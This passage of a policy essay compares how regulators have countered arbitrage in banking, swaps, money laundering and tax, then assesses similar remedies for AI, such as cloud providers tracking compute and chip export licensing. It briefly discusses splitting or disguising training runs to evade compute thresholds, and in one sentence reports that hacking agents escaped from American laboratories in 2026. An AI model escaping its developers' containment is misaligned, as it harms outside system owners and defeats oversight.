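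Home supervisors have this wider role partly because of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg and its main subsidiaries were there and in the Cayman Islands, but its managers worked largely from London. No single regulator was responsible for the whole group, so each regulator saw only part of the accounts. Regulators in several countries shut the bank in July 1991 after auditors reported fraud on a huge scale.

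In 1992 the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on international standards, adopted four minimum rules:

1. A capable home authority should supervise an international banking group as a whole, using accounts that combine all its parts. This is called consolidated supervision.
2. A bank needs the consent of both its home authority and the host country's authority before it opens an office abroad.
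3. The home authority must be able to get information from the foreign offices.
4. A host country that finds any of these conditions missing may restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

The fourth rule makes the others enforceable, because a bank with a weak home supervisor can lose access to the markets it wants. It's hard to measure how much fraud or risk these rules prevented, since the main banking countries adopted them at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

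Consolidated supervision also depends on the quality of the home authority. The insurer AIG owned a small savings bank, which made the OTS, a weak regulator, the supervisor of the whole group. The OTS did not stop AIG's financial products unit, which operated largely from London, from selling the credit insurance contracts that brought AIG close to collapse in 2008.

### Swaps without a guarantee

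AIG's contracts were a type of swap, an agreement in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or a borrower's default. The Dodd-Frank Act brought most swaps under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which then had to decide which foreign trades to cover. Under guidance the CFTC issued in 2013, American rules on reporting, trading and central clearing could apply to a London affiliate's swaps if its American parent bank guaranteed them. Without the guarantee, the affiliate's trades with foreign clients mostly fell outside those rules.

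This trigger made sense because a guarantee sends the affiliate's losses back to the American bank, as Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, explains in its *Cross Border Guarantee Fact Sheet* (2014). But a bank can remove a guarantee by changing its contracts, without moving any traders or clients. Another campaign group, Americans for Financial Reform, said in a later letter that it had warned the CFTC in 2012 that this could become a major loophole (AFR (2014)).

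The banks that removed guarantees included Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley. Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, reported that analysts had seen hundreds of billions of dollars of American banks' trades disappear from the market data. The CFTC learned that staff in the United States had arranged and negotiated some of these swaps before the banks formally assigned them to foreign affiliates.

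The risk probably did not leave the United States with the paperwork. Trading continued after the guarantees ended, although Better Markets argued that most clients would refuse to deal with an affiliate that had no guarantee. Some affiliates may have had enough capital of their own to reassure clients. Clients may also have expected the parent to pay anyway, as Citigroup did in 2007 when it took on $49 billion of assets from investment funds it had no legal duty to rescue.

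In 2015 CFTC chairman Timothy Massad proposed covering large banks' foreign affiliates even without a guarantee, as Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* reported. The proposal would apply if the parent included the affiliate in its consolidated accounts. Avoiding it would normally mean giving up control of the affiliate, which costs far more than editing a contract. However, *Double standards*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, pointed out that the proposal covered only margin, the collateral that the two sides post against losses. The earlier guidance still let the affiliates escape the other rules.

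The CFTC adopted the margin rule in 2016. In 2020 it extended some other requirements to important foreign subsidiaries without a guarantee, but exempted those in banking groups that the Federal Reserve already supervises as a whole. The exemption left out the large banks that had caused the problem. It is defensible if the Federal Reserve monitors the same risks, though its supervision doesn't replace public reporting of trades. Some former regulators had argued for leaving such trades to foreign authorities, because applying US rules to them would cause conflict with countries that had their own rules.

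### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards for preventing money laundering. It can't fine a country, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses in their laws or enforcement. Banks elsewhere may then check payments to and from those countries more closely or stop handling them.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was gray-listed. It used machine learning to choose which differences between countries to account for. The figure refers to quarterly GDP, as The Shift News explains in *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop* (2021), so the fall equals about 1.9% of annual GDP. For Malta, which was gray-listed in June 2021, the estimate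 implied a loss of about €247 million.

A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, gives a much smaller effect, between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or €42–85 million for an economy of Malta's size. It compared countries over time, accounting for many other factors. It also looked for a sudden change around when the FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This second method is good at excluding slow changes such as a recession, but it misses money that left earlier, because companies can often predict a listing. Effects on money leaving the listed countries were smaller and less certain.

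Even the lower figure is enough to worry a finance minister, but neither study measures money laundering. Inflows may fall because criminals have gone elsewhere, or because cautious banks have cut off honest exporters and migrants' families. Listing penalizes a whole country for its government's failings, and a criminal with accounts in several countries may adapt more easily than a small business with only one account.

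### Exchanging bank information

Tax havens used to help foreigners hide money by keeping bank accounts secret. A foreign tax authority could ask a haven for information, but it usually had to know whose accounts to ask about. The Common Reporting Standard, announced in 2014, made the exchange automatic. Banks find out where account holders are resident for tax and report their balances and income to the local tax authority, which sends the information to the holders' home tax authorities every year. Together with a separate American system, the standard now covers more than 100 jurisdictions and close to $17 trillion in financial assets, according to *When Bankers Become Informants* (2025).

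*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) estimated that the standard reduced cross-border deposits in havens by 11.9% by late 2017. A later version puts the fall at 11.5%. The method, summarised in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, compares deposits in havens with deposits in other countries, where owners had less reason to react. This makes a general change, such as lower interest rates, a less likely explanation for the result.

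In *Hidden Treasures*, Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) found that offshore deposits fell by more, 25%. They used data from 39 reporting countries between 1995 and 2018 and looked at automatic exchange more broadly, including the American system, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. But both estimates measure deposits, and a fall in deposits doesn't prove that the owners have started paying tax.

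In *Lost in Information*, Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2024) examined bank transfers to Norway and found that more money returned from havens after the standard took effect, and that the standard's success depends on how well each country enforces it. The EU Tax Observatory's ten-year review, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), concludes that the standard has significantly reduced opportunities for cross-border evasion.

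Other owners moved their money to countries or assets that the standard does not cover. Casi and colleagues found signs that deposits were going to the United States, which has not joined. American law makes foreign banks report on American customers, but the United States sends back less information about foreigners' accounts. Money also moved into uncovered assets such as property. The economists Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry studied British property owned through offshore companies and estimated that about a quarter of the money that left havens because of the standard went into real estate.

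### The 15% minimum tax

Companies can openly avoid tax by recording their profits in a country with a low rate. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a global minimum tax of 15%. If the low-tax country charges less than that, other countries can collect the difference. The minimum applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose a German group records €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven collects €5 million, which is €10 million less than the 15% minimum requires. The haven may collect the difference itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany may collect it as the parent company's home. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule", which Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* describes.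 The example ignores a deduction for staff and buildings in the haven.

The group pays €15 million in each case, so the haven can't protect it by keeping its own rate low. If the haven doesn't collect the €10 million, another government will. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. Ireland, whose ordinary rate is 12.5%, expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times (2026) in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost*.

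By these sums, companies are paying more tax, but a lot of profit is still in the same places. Moving €100 million from Germany, where the rate is about 30%, to the haven used to save the group €25 million. It now saves €15 million, so the incentive is smaller but still exists.

On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement that weakens the global minimum tax for American companies. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American parent are exempt from the top-up taxes that a parent company's country or third countries would collect, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). The stated reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly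 enough. Other countries can qualify if their own systems meet the conditions, but only the United States qualified at the start, according to RSM.

The arrangement leaves domestic top-up taxes in force, which Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* confirms. The result for the €100 million now depends on both countries:

| Parent company's country | Does the haven have its own top-up tax? | Who may collect the missing €10 million? |
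|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | The haven |
| Germany | No | Germany |
| United States | Yes | The haven |
| United States | No | No other country, though the American minimum tax may apply |

In the last case the group may pay less than 15% on its haven profits. The American tax pools profits from all foreign countries, so high taxes paid in one can make up for low taxes in another. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the arrangement to abandoning the global minimum tax. That seems reasonable while most of the important havens collect the top-up tax themselves, but a haven that wants to attract American groups now has a reason to repeal its top-up tax.

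Countries may also compete by giving tax revenue back to companies. A haven could collect 15% and then subsidise the same companies' research or wages. The January agreement made this easier by treating some tax incentives tied to real activity more favourably. Speck asks whether such incentives will start another race to the bottom, though subsidies for real jobs are at least harder to get for a company that has only a mailing address in the country.

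### Following the activity or the label

| Remedy | What it follows | Measured effect | Remaining way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on switching supervisor | A formal enforcement action | No clear estimate | Switching before the action |
| Consolidated supervision | The whole banking group | No clear estimate | A weak home supervisor |
| Original swap rules | The parent's guarantee | Hundreds of billions of dollars of trades left the data | Removing the guarantee |
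| Grey list | The country's laws and enforcement | Inflows down 1.3–7.6% of quarterly GDP | Countries not on the list |
| Exchange of bank information | The account holder's tax residence | Haven deposits down 11.5–25% | The United States; property |
| 15% minimum tax | A group's profit in each country | Higher revenue in several low-tax countries | Subsidies; the exemption for American groups |

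The swap rules failed because they depended on a document that banks could change while barely affecting their business. The later margin rule depended on whether the bank controlled the affiliate, and a bank can't give up control without losing the business too. Tax authorities' exchange of information works similarly. A German saver gains nothing by moving an account from Jersey to Singapore, because both report to Germany. To avoid being reported, the saver has to move the money outside the network, buy something it doesn't cover or change tax residence.

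A remedy that follows the activity can still fail if a large country stays out. Small havens joined the exchange of information and adopted top-up taxes because other countries could threaten their access to capital or collect the tax themselves. No other country had comparable power over the United States, which could retaliate. In 2025 Congress considered a punitive tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies, and dropped it after the other G7 governments agreed to the exemption.

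## Which of these countermeasures can work for AI?

Market-access rules, function-based definitions and refusal by suppliers can work against AI companies that need customers or rented chips in a country that enforces its rules. They do little about someone who downloads a model and runs it from a country whose government has no interest in stopping them. Shipping has no close equivalent of this second case, because a ship must enter Rotterdam to unload there, and inspectors can reach it in port. An AI model can serve users in Rotterdam from a server anywhere, and anyone who has downloaded it can run a copy without the developer knowing.

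### Conditions for a remedy to transfer

The experience of ports, banks and tax authorities suggests four conditions:

1. The developer needs access to the market. Clearview AI could ignore European fines because it had no business there to lose.
2. An inspector can observe the system or its effects. A second hull is visible, but the purpose of a training run often isn't.
3. Some supplier can refuse service, as insurers can with a ship that loses its classification.
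4. Changing the label is costly. American banks escaped the swap rules by deleting a guarantee, which cost them very little.

A remedy doesn't need to meet all four conditions. Tax authorities can't see inside a foreign account, for example, but banks report the balance to them. But if the first and third both fail, a government has nothing to withhold, as Europe found with the shadow fleet.

### Definitions that follow use

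A function-based definition makes it harder to escape a rule by relabelling a system, because the company has to change what the system does or how people use it. Several laws already work this way, including the EU court's test for credit scores and, at least as written, California's new definition of an autonomous vehicle.

Such a definition can still fail if it depends on a feature that engineers can easily change. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a small car for 2001 to count as a "light truck" under American environmental rules, although drivers used it as a car. An AI developer can likewise design a training run to stay just below a computing threshold. The developer would find it harder to redesign a CV ranker so that employers no longer used it to choose staff.

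Protective technology can have the same effect. Privacy laws generally cover information about identifiable people. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how companies can use encryption, or synthetic data that imitates real records, to argue that they no longer handle such information. Yew and Judge don't dismiss these tools, which may bring real privacy benefits, but they want technical experts to help assess whether a tool gives the protection its owner advertises. Without such experts, an authority must either believe the company or distrust a technique that might deserve encouragement.

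The main objection to broad definitions is that they cover people who pose little risk. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI Act adds as much as 17% to the development cost of affected systems. For a start-up spending €500,000 on its product, that is up to €85,000. A doctoral student who publishes a model has no compliance budget. Legislators can reduce the problem by attaching lighter duties to the broader definition, as Connecticut did, or by adding exemptions, though each exemption gives companies another label they can claim to avoid oversight.

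### Making the claimant prove it

A government could require anyone who relies on an exemption to register the claim first. The entry for the CV ranker's "research pilot" would name the exemption, the question under study, the number of employers and an end date. If an authority challenged the claim, the company would have to prove it. An Amsterdam court reached a similar result without a register when Uber couldn't document its human reviews.

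The EU already requires registration when a provider declares that a listed system is not high-risk, but not when a company says that its system is research or that a model is for internal use. A new American rule on chip exports also requires companies to report when they use an exemption. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. They don't need one for customers with an American parent company, but they must file monthly reports on these sales, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government therefore learns who is using the exemption, which New York City never does with its hiring law.

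A register would make relabelling riskier, but perhaps not enough to deter it. Suppose a register let an authority examine one system in five instead of one in ten, and the burden of proof raised the share of examined labels it rejected from 50% to 80%. If the authority still fined half of the companies whose labels it rejected, the chance of a fine would rise from the earlier 2.5% to 8% (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5). For the ranker's maker, that is well above the break-even point of 2.3% if the fine is €15 million, but far below the 23% needed if the fine is €1.5 million.

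Universities could fairly object that they would be filling in forms because of other people's dishonesty. A register limited to systems that affect real people, or to very large training runs, would spare most universities. Companies would want to keep unannounced projects confidential, which a register open only to the authority would allow. Neither version would catch a company that claims it needs no exemption because the law doesn't cover it.

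### Independent classification

A register still records the company's own opinion of its system. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Yew and colleagues cite, has criticised the AI Act's exception from the high-risk class, which companies assess for themselves. An independent assessor could instead decide whether the exception applies.

American export law now uses outside testing for chips. Since January 2026, the government has reviewed some exports of advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include third-party testing in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards against remote access.

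Chips suit this remedy because a laboratory can measure their speed. An assessor could also test whether a model can find flaws in software. But the CV ranker's class depends on its use, so an assessor would struggle to classify it before anyone had bought it. For such systems, an authority would probably learn more by sending assessors to a random sample of customers after launch.

The tests themselves are also disputed. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to California's SB 1047 by citing the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Yew and Judge argue that companies' evaluation frameworks can steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Both points can be true, because companies can benefit from the immaturity of the tests. To avoid the conflict of interest that ships' classification societies have, an AI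 authority could appoint the assessor itself and bill the developer.

### Cloud providers as inspectors

Many developers rent the chips for training their models from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving these providers duties like those of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. They describe four roles and assess whether each is technically possible:

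| Role | What the provider would do | Possible with current methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models from theft | Against opportunists, but not against expert, well-funded attackers |
| Record keeper | Keep data on who used how much computing power | Yes; providers collect much of this for billing |
| Verifier | Check the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of computing | Probably, for large jobs |
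| Enforcer | Cut off customers who break the rules | Yes for an account, but not for a particular model |

A provider can't currently check what data a customer trained on, or whether a safety test took place, without seeing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help. It uses protected areas inside chips to let a customer prove one fact about a computing job while hiding everything else. But Yew and Judge worry about this kind of technology, because a provider that can't see a customer's work has less to report. A regulator would have to specify which facts the customer must prove.

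Measuring the amount of computing is easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation:

operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. The chips would perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, after about 58 days. The provider could work this out from its billing records without looking at the model.

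The obvious way around this is to split the training run between providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard for the largest models, because each generation needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is 10^26 and a new model needs 10^27, the developer has to find more than ten providers with enough chips and get them to work together. Splitting is easier near the threshold, since a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would need only two providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore concludes that providers would probably have to share records, and Heim and colleagues note that sharing them raises questions of antitrust law and commercial secrecy.

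A customer might also disguise a training run as another kind of workload. Doing so wastes computing power, which is expensive at that scale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically tested how well workload classification works against customers who try to evade it.

A bigger weakness is that a provider has little reason to report a developer whose progress it profits from. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties with Microsoft and Amazon. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to providers' internal use, and suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. Governments would therefore still need to inspect the developers that matter most.

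Privacy is the most common objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which considers customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal covers a few large companies, while laws such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals. That is a good answer for training but a less convincing one for the everyday use of finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a provider would then have to sort through huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

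### Renting chips that a company can't buy

The United States has moved towards customer checks twice. An October 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to make American providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department proposed detailed rules, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The second attempt came from export control. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

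Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. They must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence.

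The rule is harder than most to escape by relabelling. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of the listed countries. A Chinese company therefore can't escape the rule by opening a subsidiary in Dubai unless it hides who owns the subsidiary, which is evasion rather than legal avoidance.

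Finding hidden customers will be difficult. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. A supplier can stop such a company by refusing to sell to it, but Nvidia did so only after Megaspeed had built a business on its chips.

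The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so there is no record of results yet. It is also a national security measure that selects customers by nationality, and it doesn't require anyone to train a model safely. But it establishes that a government can make foreign data centres check their customers if the data centres depend on its chips. A safety law could use the same mechanism.

Congress is divided over how much to require of cloud providers. The House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further and proposes that providers worldwide refuse to supply large amounts of computing power to anyone they haven't verified.

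Without an agreement between countries, customers may move to providers in places with fewer checks. Reporting on foreign customers also creates legal conflict. Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, so a provider that followed American law by reporting its German customers to the US government might break European law. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information.

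### App stores and payment firms

App stores and payment firms can reach operators too small for a cloud provider to notice. A "nudify" app can run on a few chips, but it needs customers who can find it and pay. An app store can remove it in a day, without finding out who owns it or where its servers are.

These companies act on general laws and their own terms of service, since few AI laws specifically require them to refuse service. A payment firm that fears a penalty may drop a lawful image generator along with the abusive ones, and the developer may have nobody to appeal to. A fair version of this remedy would require a reason for each refusal and a quick review. Even then, operators can move to ordinary websites and take cryptocurrency, though they will probably lose some customers.

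### Shared records

AI authorities have started to collect incident reports, but no international agreement pools their inspection results the way the Paris system does for ships. A shared record would also need an equivalent of a ship's permanent IMO number.

A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a model, but a little further training changes the fingerprint while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. Chips are easier to track, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends exploring a register of AI chips with unique numbers. Records could also track the company and its managers. If a chatbot's owner told Italian regulators that it was still experimental, they would then know that the same owner had described it as a finished product in Korea.

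Developers would object to sharing trade secrets with foreign governments, some of which have their own AI companies to help. A record limited to incidents, inspections and the status claimed in each country would reveal much less than technical files would. The record would also have to distinguish companies that report honestly from those that have more accidents, or developers would learn to report less.

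### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues address the problem that remains if some countries refuse to supervise their developers. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. The scheme would work like this:

1. Participating governments agree on minimum standards for AI companies and data centres.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
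3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chain includes AI from uncertified countries.
4. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. After a transition period, a country has to enforce these trade bans to keep its own certificate.

The standards could require licences for models, developers and data centres. Developers would need a licence for each model whose training computation exceeds a set threshold, such as 10^24 operations. Companies that train large models would also need a licence to operate. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too, and could not serve unlicensed developers. The 10^24 figure is a hundredth of California's threshold and would cover many ordinary developers today, but Trager and colleagues expected it to change over time.

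The fifth step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions. They also hurt the economy of the country that imposes them, so each government prefers to let others act. Under this scheme, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. The same rule could break up the scheme if a very large market left. The remaining members would have to stop trading with it or abandon the requirement, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one departure could set off others. The exemption of American companies from much of the global minimum tax suggests that governments would abandon the requirement.

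Aviation is the best precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar airlines from countries that don't. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for a good part of this decline. They also report that the share of countries complying with international anti-money-laundering standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but admit that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

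Officials can check an aircraft when it lands or a ship when it docks, but a customs officer can't see which AI model helped to design an imported engine, and software downloads don't pass through customs. The import ban would therefore depend on companies' own statements about their supply chains, which brings back the problem of declared status. The export ban is more practical because chips are much easier to control than software. Heim and colleagues consider a version based on chips alone, which would work only while the United States and its partners keep their lead in making them.

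Certification also leaves each government in charge of its own developers, as flag states are with their ships. Trager and colleagues chose this partly because the leading countries would not let international inspectors study their companies' methods. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. But a government can pass a good law and then fail to enforce it. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the GDPR. An international assessor would have to detect this kind of failure in a country that wanted to hide it.

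Countries could challenge the trade bans at the World Trade Organization, which would weigh the danger against the restriction and ask whether a milder measure would be enough. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass if they reduced the risk effectively, but it is very uncertain whether the import ban would do so.

No such organisation exists. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major countries. A small group would be quicker to set up, but other countries would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. For now, the closest legal equivalent is a threat by the United States, whose chip rule, according to Stan, allows import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

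### When different rules are useful

Certification is based on the idea that countries should share at least minimum rules, but some variety in rules is valuable. Lancieri and colleagues use the term "benign fragmentation" for countries keeping their own rules and tolerating some arbitrage. They think this works best when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from operating on a large scale.

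Rules on how people use AI often fit that description. A company can give job applicants one notice in Connecticut and another in France without building a second system to rank them. Different laws also let regulators learn from each other. For example, New York's weighting test turned out to be easy to escape, so other places can avoid copying it.

Rules on training fit much less well, because few companies can afford to train a separate leading model for each country. The case for common rules is also stronger when the harm crosses borders. Bad hiring software mostly harms applicants in the country that tolerates it, but careless tests of hacking agents put other countries at risk too. The agents that escaped from American laboratories in 2026 reached systems whose owners had no say in how the laboratories tested the agents.

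### Two operators

Suppose a large developer sells a general-purpose model to European businesses. An anonymous operator has downloaded a different model and removed its safeguards, and runs a service from abroad that uses it to write fraudulent messages to Europeans.

| Remedy | Large developer | Anonymous operator |
|---|---|---|
| Function-based definition | Makes relabelling expensive | Applies, but only on paper |
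| Exemption register | Creates a statement that an authority can check | No effect; the operator won't register |
| Independent classification | Can delay or prevent a sale | No effect |
| Market-access rules | Strong, because European revenue is at stake | Very weak |
| Refusal by cloud providers | Strong if it rents its chips | Weak; the service is too small to stand out |
| Refusal by app stores and payment firms | Strong, but seldom needed | Some effect if the service has paying customers |
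| Shared records | Follow the company from country to country | Weak; a new name costs nothing |
| Certification of countries | Works through its home government | Works only if the host country wants a certificate and can find the operator |

The remedies reinforce one another when applied to the large developer. A false entry in a register becomes evidence in a market-access case, and the authority can check what the company told it about a training run against cloud records. The company's best remaining way to avoid oversight is to keep a model internal, because it needs no customers for that model and may own the chips.

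Almost none of the conditions for a successful remedy are met in the operator's case. It might need to rent only eight chips, about 1% of the threshold in the new American rule, or it could buy a few and rent none. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that, for this reason, capable downloadable models make controls on large cloud providers partly obsolete. The victims can see the system's effects but not who runs it.

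Ordinary fraud law still applies to the operator, and police sometimes catch operators through their payments or mistakes. AI regulation has more influence earlier, when the model's original developer decides whether to publish it. That developer usually has a name, an office and customers, so an authority can require tests of what the model could do once somebody removes its safeguards. The tests would have to happen before release, because no authority can recall the copies afterwards. They would delay some useful models and might prevent a few from being released.
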